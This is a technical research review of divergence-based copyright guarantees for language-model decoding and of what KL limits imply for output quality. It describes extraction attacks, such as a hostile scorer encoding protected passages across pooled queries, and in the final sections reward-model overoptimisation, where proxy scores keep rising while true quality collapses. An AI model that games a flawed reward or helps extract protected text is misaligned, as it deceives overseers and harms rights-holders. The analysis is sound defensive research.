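KL needs an extra assumption to give a strong limit, and Vyas and colleagues provide one. They prove that if the log-ratio of q to the safe model stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ, then the event's probability is at most e^((1 + ε) × K) × P + δ. This is nearly as strong as the max-divergence limit when ε and δ are small. In the example, though, the log-ratio is never near its average of 5, and no choice of ε and δ gives a limit below 1. The assumption excludes samplers that usually behave like the safe model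 but sometimes recite, which are the ones that make the KL limit weak.

### When the budget reaches the surprisal

A budget at least as large as a text's surprisal under the safe model, S, does not limit how often a sampler can return that text. Even a sampler that returns it every time stays within the budget, because its log-ratio is always S, so its KL divergence and max-divergence are both exactly S.

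If the budget K is below S, the event cannot be certain under q. Certainty would mean a = 1, and the inequality for KL would become ln(1/P) ≤ K, which is false when K is below S. The same holds for max-divergence, because it is never smaller than KL. Vijayavallabh proves that the threshold is the same for every Rényi divergence of order 1 or more, a family that runs from KL to max-divergence. The choice of measure affects only what the budget guarantees below the threshold.

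The table applies both limits to an event with a surprisal of 159.8 nats:

| Budget (nats) | KL limit on the event's probability | Max-divergence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.16 | 0.027 | about 10⁻⁶⁷·⁶ |
| 50 | 0.32 | about 10⁻⁴⁷·⁷ |
| 100 | 0.63 | about 10⁻²⁶ |
| 150 | 0.94 | about 0.00006 |
| 159.8 or more | 1 | 1 |

Copyright suits this kind of guarantee because the forbidden event is a long, specific text, which has a high surprisal. Many other harms have far lower surprisals. If a safe model gives dangerous advice in one response in 1,000, that event has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. A KL budget of 2 nats for the whole response would allow dangerous advice with a probability of up to 39%, and a budget of 7 nats would allow it every time.

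### What anchored decoding's budget guarantees

Vijayavallabh measured the surprisal of 758 passages from 16 copyrighted novels under TinyComma, the safe model. When the prompt is the novel's true preceding text, the next 50 tokens have a median surprisal of 159.8 nats, or about 3.2 nats per token.

An allowance of 0.5 nats per token over 200 tokens gives a KL budget of 100 nats, which limits the probability of the median 50-token passage to 0.63. At 3 nats per token, which Vijayavallabh takes to be the authors' own setting, the budget is 600 nats and no longer limits that probability. Best-of-64 sampling from the same safe model has a max-divergence of at most 4.16 nats, which limits the probability to about 10⁻⁶⁷·⁶.

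The budget grows with the maximum length of the response, while a copied passage can be short. For a 200-token response, the guarantee becomes vacuous at these allowances:

| Length of the copied text | Median surprisal (nats) | Allowance per token at which the bound is vacuous |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 32.0 | 0.16 |
| 20 tokens | 63.9 | 0.32 |
| 50 tokens | 159.8 | 0.80 |
| 64 tokens | 204.8 | 1.02 |
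| 100 tokens | 319.7 | 1.60 |

At 3 nats per token, the budget rules out nothing about a copied text until the text fills about 188 of the 200 tokens. The problem extends beyond the 16 novels to a separate collection of passages from 100 books, where a 600-nat budget ruled out nothing for 98.7% of the passages in one half of the collection and for all of them in the other.

These figures apply when the sampler can use the whole budget on the copied passage. Anchored decoding releases its allowance gradually, so its proof gives a tighter limit for the early part of a response. In the first 50 tokens, the sampler can use at most 50 times the per-token allowance. For a copy that begins at the first token, the limit therefore falls from 0.63 to about 0.16 at 0.5 nats per token, and from 1 to about 0.94 at 3 nats. A copy that begins later can also use allowance saved from earlier tokens.

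A budget small enough to make the KL guarantee strong leaves the stronger model little room to influence the output. Limiting the median passage to a probability of 1% requires a budget of about 1.5 nats for the entire response. By the chain rule, the sampler could then diverge from the safe model by more than 1 nat at no more than 1.5 tokens per response on average. For the same budget, the max-divergence version of anchored decoding limits the passage's probability much more tightly, to about 10⁻²⁶ at 100 nats, but it becomes vacuous at the same threshold as the KL guarantee.

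### Where copying begins

A sampler may not copy even when the bound is vacuous. To find out when copying starts in practice, Vijayavallabh fine-tuned models until they had memorised protected passages, then used them as the stronger model in anchored decoding. The tests covered nine pairs of models and a range of allowances. Each response's score was the share of the original's words that it reproduced in nearly exact runs of at least 20 words. Vijayavallabh took copying to have started when the average score reached 1%.

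Copying began at allowances between 2.1 and 3.5 nats per token. These allowances were 0.88 to 1.17 times the passages' average surprisal per token under each safe model, which is a narrower range. For example, when TinyComma was paired with a memorising version of Llama 8B, the average surprisal was 3.24 nats per token and copying began at 2.87.

This roughly matches the theory. A copy that starts at the first token uses up to its surprisal, about s nats per token, and anchored decoding releases k nats per token, so the budget covers the whole copy once k reaches s. The published budget's guarantee had become vacuous well before then, at 8% to 17% of the average surprisal per token for a 50-token passage.

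The starting point is still approximate. When Vijayavallabh varied how long one model trained on the passages, its starting point moved from 0.88 to 1.35 times the average surprisal. Two formulas that were more detailed also failed to predict it. One subtracted the memorising model's surprisal, on the reasoning that the KL budget only has to cover the difference between the models.

Another test isolated memorisation more cleanly by pairing a 7-billion-parameter safe model with a copy of itself that had trained on the protected passages. Anchored decoding reproduced none of the text at allowances up to 1 nat per token, 4.8% at 3 nats, 19.7% at 5 and 72% at 20, where the sampler was identical to the memorising copy. The proof stops excluding a short passage at a lower allowance than the one at which copying begins. Between those two allowances the protection is real, but only experiments support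 it.

The same gap appears with short texts. Vijayavallabh prompted TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B with the first halves of 1,049 famous quotations by authors alive in or after 1956. He then checked whether the response, which could be up to 64 tokens, continued with the second half, ignoring case and punctuation.

| Sampler | Budget (nats) | Quotations for which the bound is vacuous | Responses that copied |
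|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0 | none | 0.03% |
| Anchored decoding, 0.5 nats per token | 32 | 44.5% | 0% |
| Anchored decoding, 1 nat per token | 64 | 78.9% | 0.25% |
| Anchored decoding, 3 nats per token | 192 | 99.9% | 9.7% |
| Anchored decoding, 10 nats per token | 640 | 100% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | no limit | 100% | 76.4% |

At 0.5 nats per token, the proof could not rule out copying for nearly half the quotations, but the sampler copied none of them because the initial deduction meant the safe model chose the opening words. At 3 nats per token, the sampler still reduced copying by almost 90%. The reductions that He and colleagues measured on novels are likewise evidence about the prompts and models they tested. Their *Goldfinch* example at 10 nats per token had a total budget of 2,000 nats, far too large to rule out copying a short passage.

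The proof covers even the worst sampler within the budget, one that uses all its divergence to recite a single text. Anchored decoding does not use its divergence that way, so it can copy less than its guarantee allows. But users can make copying easier. At 3 nats per token, the sampler with TinyComma and the memorising Llama 8B reproduced 1.2% of the protected text in response to a single prompt, and 9.7% when the prompts supplied the true text before each 50-token window.

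Replacing KL with a stricter Rényi divergence cut copying from 9.7% to 0.1%, although the budget was still 600 nats, too large to give a meaningful guarantee. On ordinary prompts, the stricter measure constrained the sampler at 99.6% of tokens, compared with 0.4% under KL. It therefore reduced copying by keeping the sampler away from the stronger model at almost every token.

The quotations also show why the choice of event matters. Every exact second half has a surprisal above best-of-64's limit of 4.16 nats. But a scorer that always picked the quotation when it appeared among the draws would still have returned four of the 1,049, because the test ignored case and punctuation. The safe model wrote some version of each of those four in 1.6% to 14.1% of its draws, and a probability of 1.6% is a surprisal of 4.1 nats, just inside the limit. The guarantee is weaker for a set of near-copies than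 for one exact string, and rights-holders usually care about the whole set.

### Many queries

All these limits apply to one response to one prompt. Cohen proves that for any per-query limit on max-divergence, there is a model that meets it and still lets a user reconstruct its entire training set with probability above 99%. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the length of the data and the inverse of the limit.

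For example, a model that answers every prompt with a fair coin toss has had no access to any data, so it can serve as the safe model. Suppose another model treats each prompt as a request for one binary digit of its training data and answers correctly 55% of the time. Each answer is at most 1.1 times as likely as under the safe model, so the max-divergence is only 0.095 nats. But a user who asks for the same digit 1,000 times and takes the more common answer will be right more than 99.9% of the time, and can then do the same for the next digit.

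A limit that varies with the prompt can fail on a single query. Vyas and colleagues describe an algorithm that trains two models on separate parts of the data, so that each work appears in only one part. It then samples from the overlap between the models' distributions. The divergence is small on prompts where the two models agree, but it has no fixed ceiling where they disagree. Cohen constructs a training method that makes this algorithm return a whole work verbatim when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. The algorithm meets its stated limit on that prompt, but the limit is too large to prevent the copying.

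Cohen's alternative applies to everything a user does with a model, not to each response separately. It protects users who would have been very unlikely to copy a work if the model had not been trained on it. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one item of data can change the model, provides this protection if no copyrighted expression appears in more than one item.

Selecting one of n draws from a safe model adds only ln n nats to the total limit with each response. With 64 draws, the total stays below 159.8 nats, the value for the median 50-token passage, for 38 responses. With eight draws, it stays below that value for 76 responses. Anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token exceeds it on the second response. These counts apply to a passage that users piece together from several responses. The probability that any single response contains the whole passage stays below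 10⁻⁶⁰ even after 10,000 queries to best-of-64.

To use up the combined limit, someone would need a scorer that knows the protected work and helps the user obtain it. Vijayavallabh simulated this with a user who already had the first 20 tokens of a passage and asked for one more token at a time. After 50 queries with 64 draws each, the limit was vacuous for 88 of 100 passages, but the attack had not completed any passage. The scorer could return only tokens that the safe model had proposed, and the correct next token was among the draws only 12% of the time.

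A scorer could instead encode a passage in its choices. One choice among 64 can carry up to 6 bits, and a practical scheme conveyed about 4. The median passage has a surprisal of 231 bits under the safe model, so a perfectly efficient code based on that model would need about 39 responses, close to where the limit becomes vacuous. Because users could pool their responses, a service that does not trust its scorer would have to apply the cap of 38 responses to all its users together, which few public services could accept. A scorer that has never seen the protected works and cannot read the user's prompt removes most of this risk, but the proof does not establish that a given scorer meets these conditions.

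### Protected models under attack

In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) tested near access-freeness as a defence for private fine-tuning data. They found that several earlier methods with such guarantees could be highly vulnerable to attempts to recover the data. The guarantees were also numerically weak. Fine-tuning can make a model almost certain of a memorised token, which lowers the probabilities of all the others, so two models can look very far apart even if they differ mainly over one token.

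Their method compares relative probabilities, meaning each token's probability divided by the geometric mean over the vocabulary. Suppose one model gives a memorised token 91% and nine others 1% each, while a second model gives all ten tokens 10%. Taking the smaller probability for each token and rescaling so the total is 100% gives the memorised token 53%, while doing the same with relative probabilities gives it 15%. The method also resets most tokens to the relative probabilities they had before fine-tuning, keeping only the changes that contribute most to the output.

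The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude smaller, and the method resisted the attacks better than earlier methods did, with no measurable loss of quality. Segal and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker can learn about the training data, under assumptions they checked in experiments. Because the method measures divergence between relative probabilities, its bounds cannot be substituted into the event limits above. A bound of 1 nat on that scale does not guarantee that every text becomes at most 2.7 times as probable.

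### If the safe model has seen the text

Every limit in this section depends on the event's probability under the safe model. If that model recites a memorised passage once in 50 responses, the passage's surprisal is 3.9 nats, and even best-of-64 provides no guarantee about it. Anchored decoding has the same weakness, even with an allowance of zero.

Vijayavallabh tested this by training twelve safe models on the protected passages and letting a hostile scorer choose among 64 draws. Six of the models never reproduced a passage closely in 25,600 draws. For the other six, the scorer multiplied the rate of copying by 1 to 7 in one run. A second run covered five of those six, and the factors were 1 to 3. The proof permits a factor of 64, but the increase was smaller because the draws for most passages contained no copy to choose. With clean safe models, the same kind of scorer found no copies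 in up to 256 draws for each of 100 passages.

A developer can look for contamination by prompting the safe model with the openings of protected passages and checking whether it continues them. Short openings can miss memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the novel used in the test, continued only one of 50 passages after 20 tokens, but 25 after 100 tokens and 31 after 150. OLMo-2-13B, which trained on openly published but not openly licensed data, continued no passages after 20 tokens and six after 100. Six models trained on openly licensed text, including the two that He and colleagues used, continued none at any of the seven lengths tested.

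Passing such a test is evidence only about the passages and prompts tested, so it does not prove that the model is clean. Leaving a book out of the training data does not remove the reviews, quotations and unauthorised copies that reproduce parts of it, and it is hard to find them all in web-scale data. The largest model to pass Vijayavallabh's test, Comma 7B, is far less capable than leading models. Training a more capable safe model on a stronger model's output would not solve the problem, because that output could contain passages the safe model is supposed never to have seen.

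## What a KL limit says about output quality

Developers who trust the reference model's quality assume that a small divergence largely preserves the model's capabilities, as Beirami and colleagues put it. To see how small the divergence has to be, suppose every response has a true quality score between 0 and 1 that developers can measure without error.

### How far the average can move

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the mean score:

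|mean score under q − mean score under p| ≤ √( KL(q||p) / 2 )

The proof starts from the event inequality used for copying. If an event has probability P under the reference and a under the sampler, the divergence between the two yes/no distributions for that event is at most KL(q||p). This divergence and its first derivative in a are both zero at a = P, and its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4. The divergence is therefore at least 2(a − P)², so no event's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). The mean of a score between 0 and 1 is the average, over all levels between 0 and 1, of the probability that the score exceeds that level, so it cannot change by more than √(KL/2) either.

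At 0.01 nats, the mean score can change by at most 0.07, and at 0.1 nats by at most 0.22. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which excludes nothing. Above about 1.6 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a tighter limit:

|mean score under q − mean score under p| ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(q||p)) )

This never quite reaches 1, but it gets very close. It is 0.93 at 2 nats and 0.99998 at 10 nats.

A tighter proof would not help, because a KL divergence of 10 nats permits almost any change in quality. Suppose that one response in 22,000 from the reference model is worthless and the rest are perfect. A sampler that returns only the worthless ones has a KL divergence of ln 22,000, or about 10 nats. Mudgal and colleagues' cut-off of 10 nats for controlled decoding therefore rests on experiments with their scores and models, and staying below it does not by itself guarantee quality.

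### The same divergence can help or harm

The formula for KL divergence does not contain a quality score, so it treats improvements and losses alike. Suppose that 90% of the base model's responses are good and the rest are bad. The event inequality gives the exact range of what a sampler can do within each limit:

| KL limit (nats) | Lowest possible share of good responses | Highest possible share |
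|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 31.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 100% |
| 2.3 | 0% | 100% |

At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, one sampler could make bad responses 100 times rarer, while another could make them more than twice as common. The effect depends on which score the method raises and how well that score tracks true quality.

A limit of 0.1 nats also allows the earlier example, in which a one-in-a-million output became 10,000 times as likely. If that output were gibberish, the mean score would fall by only about 0.01. If the limit applies only to the average over all prompts, a sampler could match the base model on 22 prompts out of 23 and diverge from it by 2.3 nats on the other, where every response could be bad.

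Staying close to a poor model also preserves its poor output. If only 5% of a base model's responses are good, no sampler within 0.1 nats of that model can raise the share above about 17%.

### The largest possible gain

Pinsker's inequality covers any score between 0 and 1, but many reward models produce scores with no fixed maximum or minimum. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves a limit for these:

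gain in mean score ≤ σ × √( 2 × KL(q||p) )

This square-root law requires the reference model's scores to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation σ, or rarer. Formally, the logarithm of the average of e^(λ × (score − mean)) must be at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. With σ = 1, the largest possible gain is 1 at 0.5 nats, 2 at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The square root in the three-token example was an approximation for small thresholds, whereas this one is an upper limit on the gain at any threshold.

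The law follows from an older result by the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. For any sampler q and any number λ,

KL(q||p) ≥ λ × (mean score under q) − ln( average of e^(λ × score) under p )

The two sides differ by the KL divergence of q from the exponential tilt of p with strength λ, which cannot be negative. They are equal when q is that tilt. Maximizing the right-hand side over λ therefore gives the exact minimum divergence needed to reach a given mean score. Substituting the sub-Gaussian condition and solving for the gain gives the square-root law. For a score between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½, so the law gives Pinsker's limit again.

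The coin example used for best-of-n shows that results can come close to these limits. The number of heads in 100 fair tosses has a mean of 50 and a σ of 5. Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.18 nats, so the square-root law limits its average to 62.6 heads, and it achieves about 62. Tossing two coins at each position and keeping the better result gives 75 heads on average. That average requires at least 12.5 nats by the square-root law and 13.1 by the exact formula, and the procedure uses 13.1.

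When high scores are more common than under a bell curve, the ceiling is higher. For a class of heavier-tailed scores called sub-gamma, Mroueh adds c × KL to the ceiling, where c measures how heavy the tail is. With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling at 8 nats rises from 4 to 8. Therefore, a reference model that occasionally writes an exceptionally good response leaves more room for improvement than one whose responses are all similar. No algorithm can exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling depends only on the reference model's scores and the divergence.

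Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact value for the best sampler under a KL penalty of β:

gain = β × ( KL(q||p) + KL(p||q) )

The formula follows from the log-ratio of the tilt to the reference, which is score/β minus a constant. The average of this log-ratio is KL(q||p) under q and −KL(p||q) under p. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant. In the three-token example, β is 1/1.29, or 0.775, and each divergence is about 0.10 nats, which gives the gain of 0.155 found earlier. When the scores follow a bell curve, the two divergences are equal and the formula becomes the square-root law.

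A developer can estimate this gain before building anything by drawing responses from the reference model, weighting each by e^(score/β), and subtracting the plain average score from the weighted average. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of responses grows, but a strong tilt requires many samples because a few high-scoring responses carry most of the weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this estimate to compare methods on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n came close to the best possible gain at each divergence, while three retraining methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short. A KL limit therefore determines the largest possible improvement, but how much of it is achieved depends on the method.

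### Improving on a weaker safe model

When the reference is a safe model that writes less well, a KL limit caps how much a sampler can improve on its quality. Suppose 10% of the safe model's responses are good. By the earlier table, with good and bad swapped, a limit of 0.1 nats allows at most 26% good responses, 1 nat allows 69%, and 2 nats allow 95%. At 2.3 nats (ln 10), every response can be good.

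The divergence needed to produce good responses depends on how often the safe model produces one unaided, not on the length of the response. If it does so once in a million times, making every response good takes 13.8 nats. Reciting a protected passage takes far more, since the median 50-token passage has a surprisal of 159.8 nats under TinyComma. Vijayavallabh concludes from this difference that a sampler could be both useful and safe. A KL limit of a few nats would let the sampler favour the safe model's better responses but would be far too small to make copying likely. However, this requires the sampler to use its divergence to improve quality.

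### Two limits on per-token methods

Vijayavallabh proves two results that make this hard for methods such as anchored decoding, which work one token at a time.

With a small budget for the whole response, a sampler must match the safe model at nearly every token. By the chain rule, the expected sum of the per-token divergences is at most the budget, K. Each token that diverges by more than ε uses more than ε of that sum, so the expected number of such tokens is at most K/ε. With a budget of 4.16 nats, the same as for best-of-64, on average at most about eight tokens can diverge by more than 0.5 nats. This limit is the same for a response of 200 tokens or 2,000, and for any schedule on which the method releases its budget.

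The same rule applies to best-of-64. Its KL divergence is at most 3.18 nats, so on average fewer than four tokens per response diverge by a full nat. It can still improve quality because it compares finished responses, whereas anchored decoding uses only the two models' probabilities for the next token. In principle, a per-token method could do equally well with a perfect version of the prefix scorer used in controlled decoding, which would predict how each token affects the quality of the finished response.

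The second result concerns larger budgets. Whenever anchored decoding uses the stronger model's distribution unchanged, it pays the full divergence between the two models at that token. It pays this whether the stronger model's choice is better or merely different, for example in tone or layout. Vijayavallabh measured the cost with TinyComma as the safe model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the stronger one, on ordinary prompts with responses of up to 200 tokens:

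| Allowance per token (nats) | Budget (nats) | Share of tokens where the limit had an effect | Divergence used (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 95.4% | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 59.2% | 78.5 |
| 1 | 200 | 20.6% | 134.1 |
| 3 | 600 | 3.3% | 165.0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.01% | 171.3 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0% | 171.3 |

Imitating the stronger model uses about 0.86 nats of KL divergence per token, and raising the limit beyond 10 changes nothing. With Llama 3.1 70B as the stronger model, the divergence was 0.91. Pairing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a smaller instruction-trained Llama model instead of TinyComma reduced it to 0.30, although that smaller model would not be safe for copyright purposes. The divergence seems to depend more on differences in training than in size.

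The gap between this KL divergence and the minimum needed for good quality grows with length, provided that the safe model can sometimes produce an excellent response unaided. If only one exact long text counts as excellent, its surprisal under the safe model also grows with length, and the result no longer shows that imitation uses more KL divergence than good quality requires.

### Quality at similar limits

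To test how the divergence affected output quality, Vijayavallabh compared responses to 500 prompts: 200 general questions, 150 requests for biographies and 150 story premises. TinyComma was the safe model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the stronger one. A language model compared each response with the stronger model's response to the same prompt, scoring a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. A method's gain is its average score minus the score of the safe model alone. Best-of-64 used scores from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to choose among TinyComma's responses.

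| Method | Limit for the whole response (nats) | Gain, Phi-3.5-mini as judge | Gain, Gemma 2 27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token mixing, whole budget available at the start | 4.16 | +0.023 | −0.027 |
| Best-of-64 | 4.16 | +0.102 | +0.176 |
| Anchored decoding, max-divergence version | 83.2 | +0.016 | +0.013 |
| Best of 64 for each 10-token block | 83.2 | +0.158 | +0.305 |
| Anchored decoding, 0.5 nats per token | 100 (KL only) | −0.003 | +0.015 |

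With Phi as the judge, the 95% interval for the quality gain is 0.078 to 0.126 for best-of-64 and −0.025 to 0.019 for anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token. The test of anchored decoding would probably have detected a true gain of 0.03 or more, so the divergence of nearly 80 nats produced little or no gain as measured by Phi. At 10 nats per token, anchored decoding gained 0.051 with a divergence of 171 nats. According to the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the best possible sampler could have achieved the same gain with 0.023 nats.

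Longer responses did not help. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, best-of-64 still gained 0.063, as scored by Phi, under the same 4.16-nat limit. Anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token had a 500-nat budget and scored 0.041 below the safe model alone.

The comparison favours selection in one respect, because the scoring model supplies information that anchored decoding does not use. Quality did not improve when Vijayavallabh chose among eight draws using only the information that anchored decoding uses, their likelihood under the stronger model. Larger scoring models also produced larger gains. Selection from the same 64 draws gained 0.023 with a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters, 0.093 with one of 1.5 billion and 0.107 with one of 7.6 billion. The limit on divergence was the same for all three, so the differences came entirely from how well each scorer ranked the draws.

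The scorer also gave oddly high scores to empty responses, and best-of-64 returned 41 of them. Phi rated these about equal to the stronger model's text. The empty responses do not explain the result, because a version that never returned one still gained 0.101 with Phi as the judge and 0.155 with Gemma.

### How reliable the judges were

Phi, which Vijayavallabh had named in advance as the main judge, gave the same verdict on only 29% to 37% of pairs when the order of the two responses was reversed, compared with 78% to 85% for Gemma. In one test, the same set of responses won 261 of 500 comparisons when shown second and 24 when shown first. The reported scores average both orders, which removes the advantage of position but leaves a lot of noise.

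Phi's ratings still reflected some real differences. Phi rated a fresh response from the stronger model 0.065 above the safe model's, and Gemma rated it 0.149 above. In both models' ratings, best-of-64 improved on the safe model, while anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token barely did. No people rated the responses, so the results measure quality only as language models score it.

### When anchored decoding comes out ahead

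The ranking depends on how the stronger model is run. In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct continued the prompt as plain text. Instruction-trained models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. The table shows Phi's score for best-of-64 minus its score for anchored decoding, so negative numbers favour anchored decoding. At the loose allowance, which is 10 nats per token for the 8B model and 20 for the 70B, the output is practically the stronger model's own.

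| Stronger model | 0.5 nats per token | Loose allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, continuing text | +0.120 | +0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, continuing text | +0.127 | +0.104 |
| 8B, temperature 0.7 and a penalty on repetition | +0.033 | −0.073 |
| 70B, temperature 0.7 and a penalty on repetition | +0.097 | +0.057 |
| 8B, chat template | +0.120 | −0.138 |

The 70B model did badly because it had no instruction training. When asked for a story, it tended to write the next post in an online forum, with a username and replies. Its text was fluent but did not follow the prompt, so a sampler that imitated it closely gained little. The chat template helped the 8B model greatly, raising its score by 0.184 over the same model continuing text.

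With the chat template, the two methods were about equal at 2 nats per token, and anchored decoding was ahead from 3 nats. At 3 nats, however, its KL budget no longer rules out copying a 50-token passage. In tests with a model that had memorised protected books, copying began at about 3.9 nats per token, with an uncertainty range of 3.0 to 4.4. A developer might still choose 3 nats for the better output, relying on experiments instead of a guarantee.

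The lower temperature and repetition penalty that He and colleagues used also helped anchored decoding with the 8B model. With a limit of 0.5 nats per token, it scored 0.083 higher than the safe model, and it matched best-of-64 once each method's own baseline was subtracted. The finding that this limit allows no improvement in quality therefore does not hold for every sampling setting.

Anchored decoding also won by 0.033 on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, with an allowance of 1 nat per token. Given about the same amount of computation as anchored decoding, best-of-n could draw only two responses and lost by 0.033. Best-of-64's advantage over anchored decoding at 10 nats per token also disappeared when the judge compared both with responses from stronger models. These differences are small, and some might change with another judge, but the larger reversal under the chat template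 also appeared with Gemma.

### Factual answers

Questions with a known answer avoid the problem of unreliable judges. On TriviaQA, with answers of up to 24 tokens, the results with TinyComma as the safe model were:

| Method | Limit for the whole answer (nats) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0 | 11.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 4.16 | 19.0% |
| Anchored decoding, 0.5 nats per token | 12 | 11.2% |
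| Anchored decoding, 1 nat per token | 24 | 11.4% |
| Anchored decoding, 3 nats per token | 72 | 16.6% |
| Anchored decoding, 20 nats per token | 480 | 61.8% |

The correct answer has a median surprisal of 5.9 nats under TinyComma, and for 90% of questions its surprisal is at most 12.1 nats. A sampler with access to the correct answers could therefore get at least 90% of questions right with a budget of 12.1 nats. At 3 nats per token, anchored decoding had six times that budget but improved on the safe model by only about five percentage points. This may be partly because a short answer begins before much of the budget has built up.

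In a separate run with 16 draws per question, the scorer raised the safe model's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points but made no detectable difference to anchored decoding at 3 or 20 nats per token.

Vijayavallabh also measured how much selection depends on what the safe model can already answer, using a majority vote among 32 draws from Comma 7B and a second set of 32 draws to identify the questions the model could sometimes answer. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, voting raised accuracy by 25.7 percentage points on the 439 problems with at least one correct answer in the second set, and left accuracy unchanged on the other 61. On TriviaQA, voting raised accuracy by 8.4 points on the 287 such questions and left it unchanged on the other 213.

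For biographies, anchored decoding was more accurate than best-of-64 but less fluent. On FActScore, which measures the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, best-of-64 did no better than TinyComma alone and scored 18 percentage points below anchored decoding at 10 nats per token. On a fluency scale from 1 to 5, applied to all 500 prompts, best-of-64 averaged 2.56 and anchored decoding 1.88.

Pairing the larger safe model, Comma 7B, with Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar result. At 0.5 nats per byte, 32.3% of the claims in anchored decoding's output were supported, compared with 10.0% for best-of-64, but that budget was too large to rule out copying a 50-token passage. At 0.1 nats per byte, where the budget does limit copying, anchored decoding's figure fell to 8.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of best-of-64.

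## When the score being optimised is wrong

Developers can rarely measure the true quality of every response, so decoding methods raise a proxy score instead, such as a reward model's rating. Suppose a scorer rates responses from 0 to 1, and the base model's responses are spread evenly over that range. For the lower nine-tenths, the score equals the true quality. The top-scoring tenth exploit a flaw in the scorer and are worthless. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

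| Draws n | KL (nats) | Mean proxy score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.443 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.285 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

With three draws, there is a 73% chance that none is a worthless high scorer, in which case the highest-scoring response is also the best. With 50 draws, that chance falls to 0.5%. The proxy score keeps rising as draws are added, so it can't be used to detect the fall in quality. A KL threshold of 3 nats would allow all of these samplers, including the 50-draw one, whose output is almost always worthless.

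### Curves fitted to real reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for true quality. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. For best-of-n, the gain in true score followed the curve

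gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 at 1 nat, peaks at 1 at 4 nats, falls back to 0.75 at 9 nats and reaches zero at 16. Whatever the constants, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same divergence.

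For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was d × (a − b × ln d). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the true score and to lower it, so developers cannot apply one method's threshold to the other. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the true score. Its effect was the same as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn this result may depend on their training settings.

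*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve fitted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

The effect of the amount of training data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a joint limit. If true scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain of at most

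σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the square-root law. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest, so no sampler can expect to do better than the best of those 2M. With p = 1, 600 comparisons support a gain of up to 3.8σ, and a budget above 7.1 nats does not raise this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons, the figures are 5.2σ and 13.3 nats. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%.

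To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true score and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The experiments are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact square-root form.

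The formula limits the gain but does not predict a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

### Unlimited proxy score at almost no divergence

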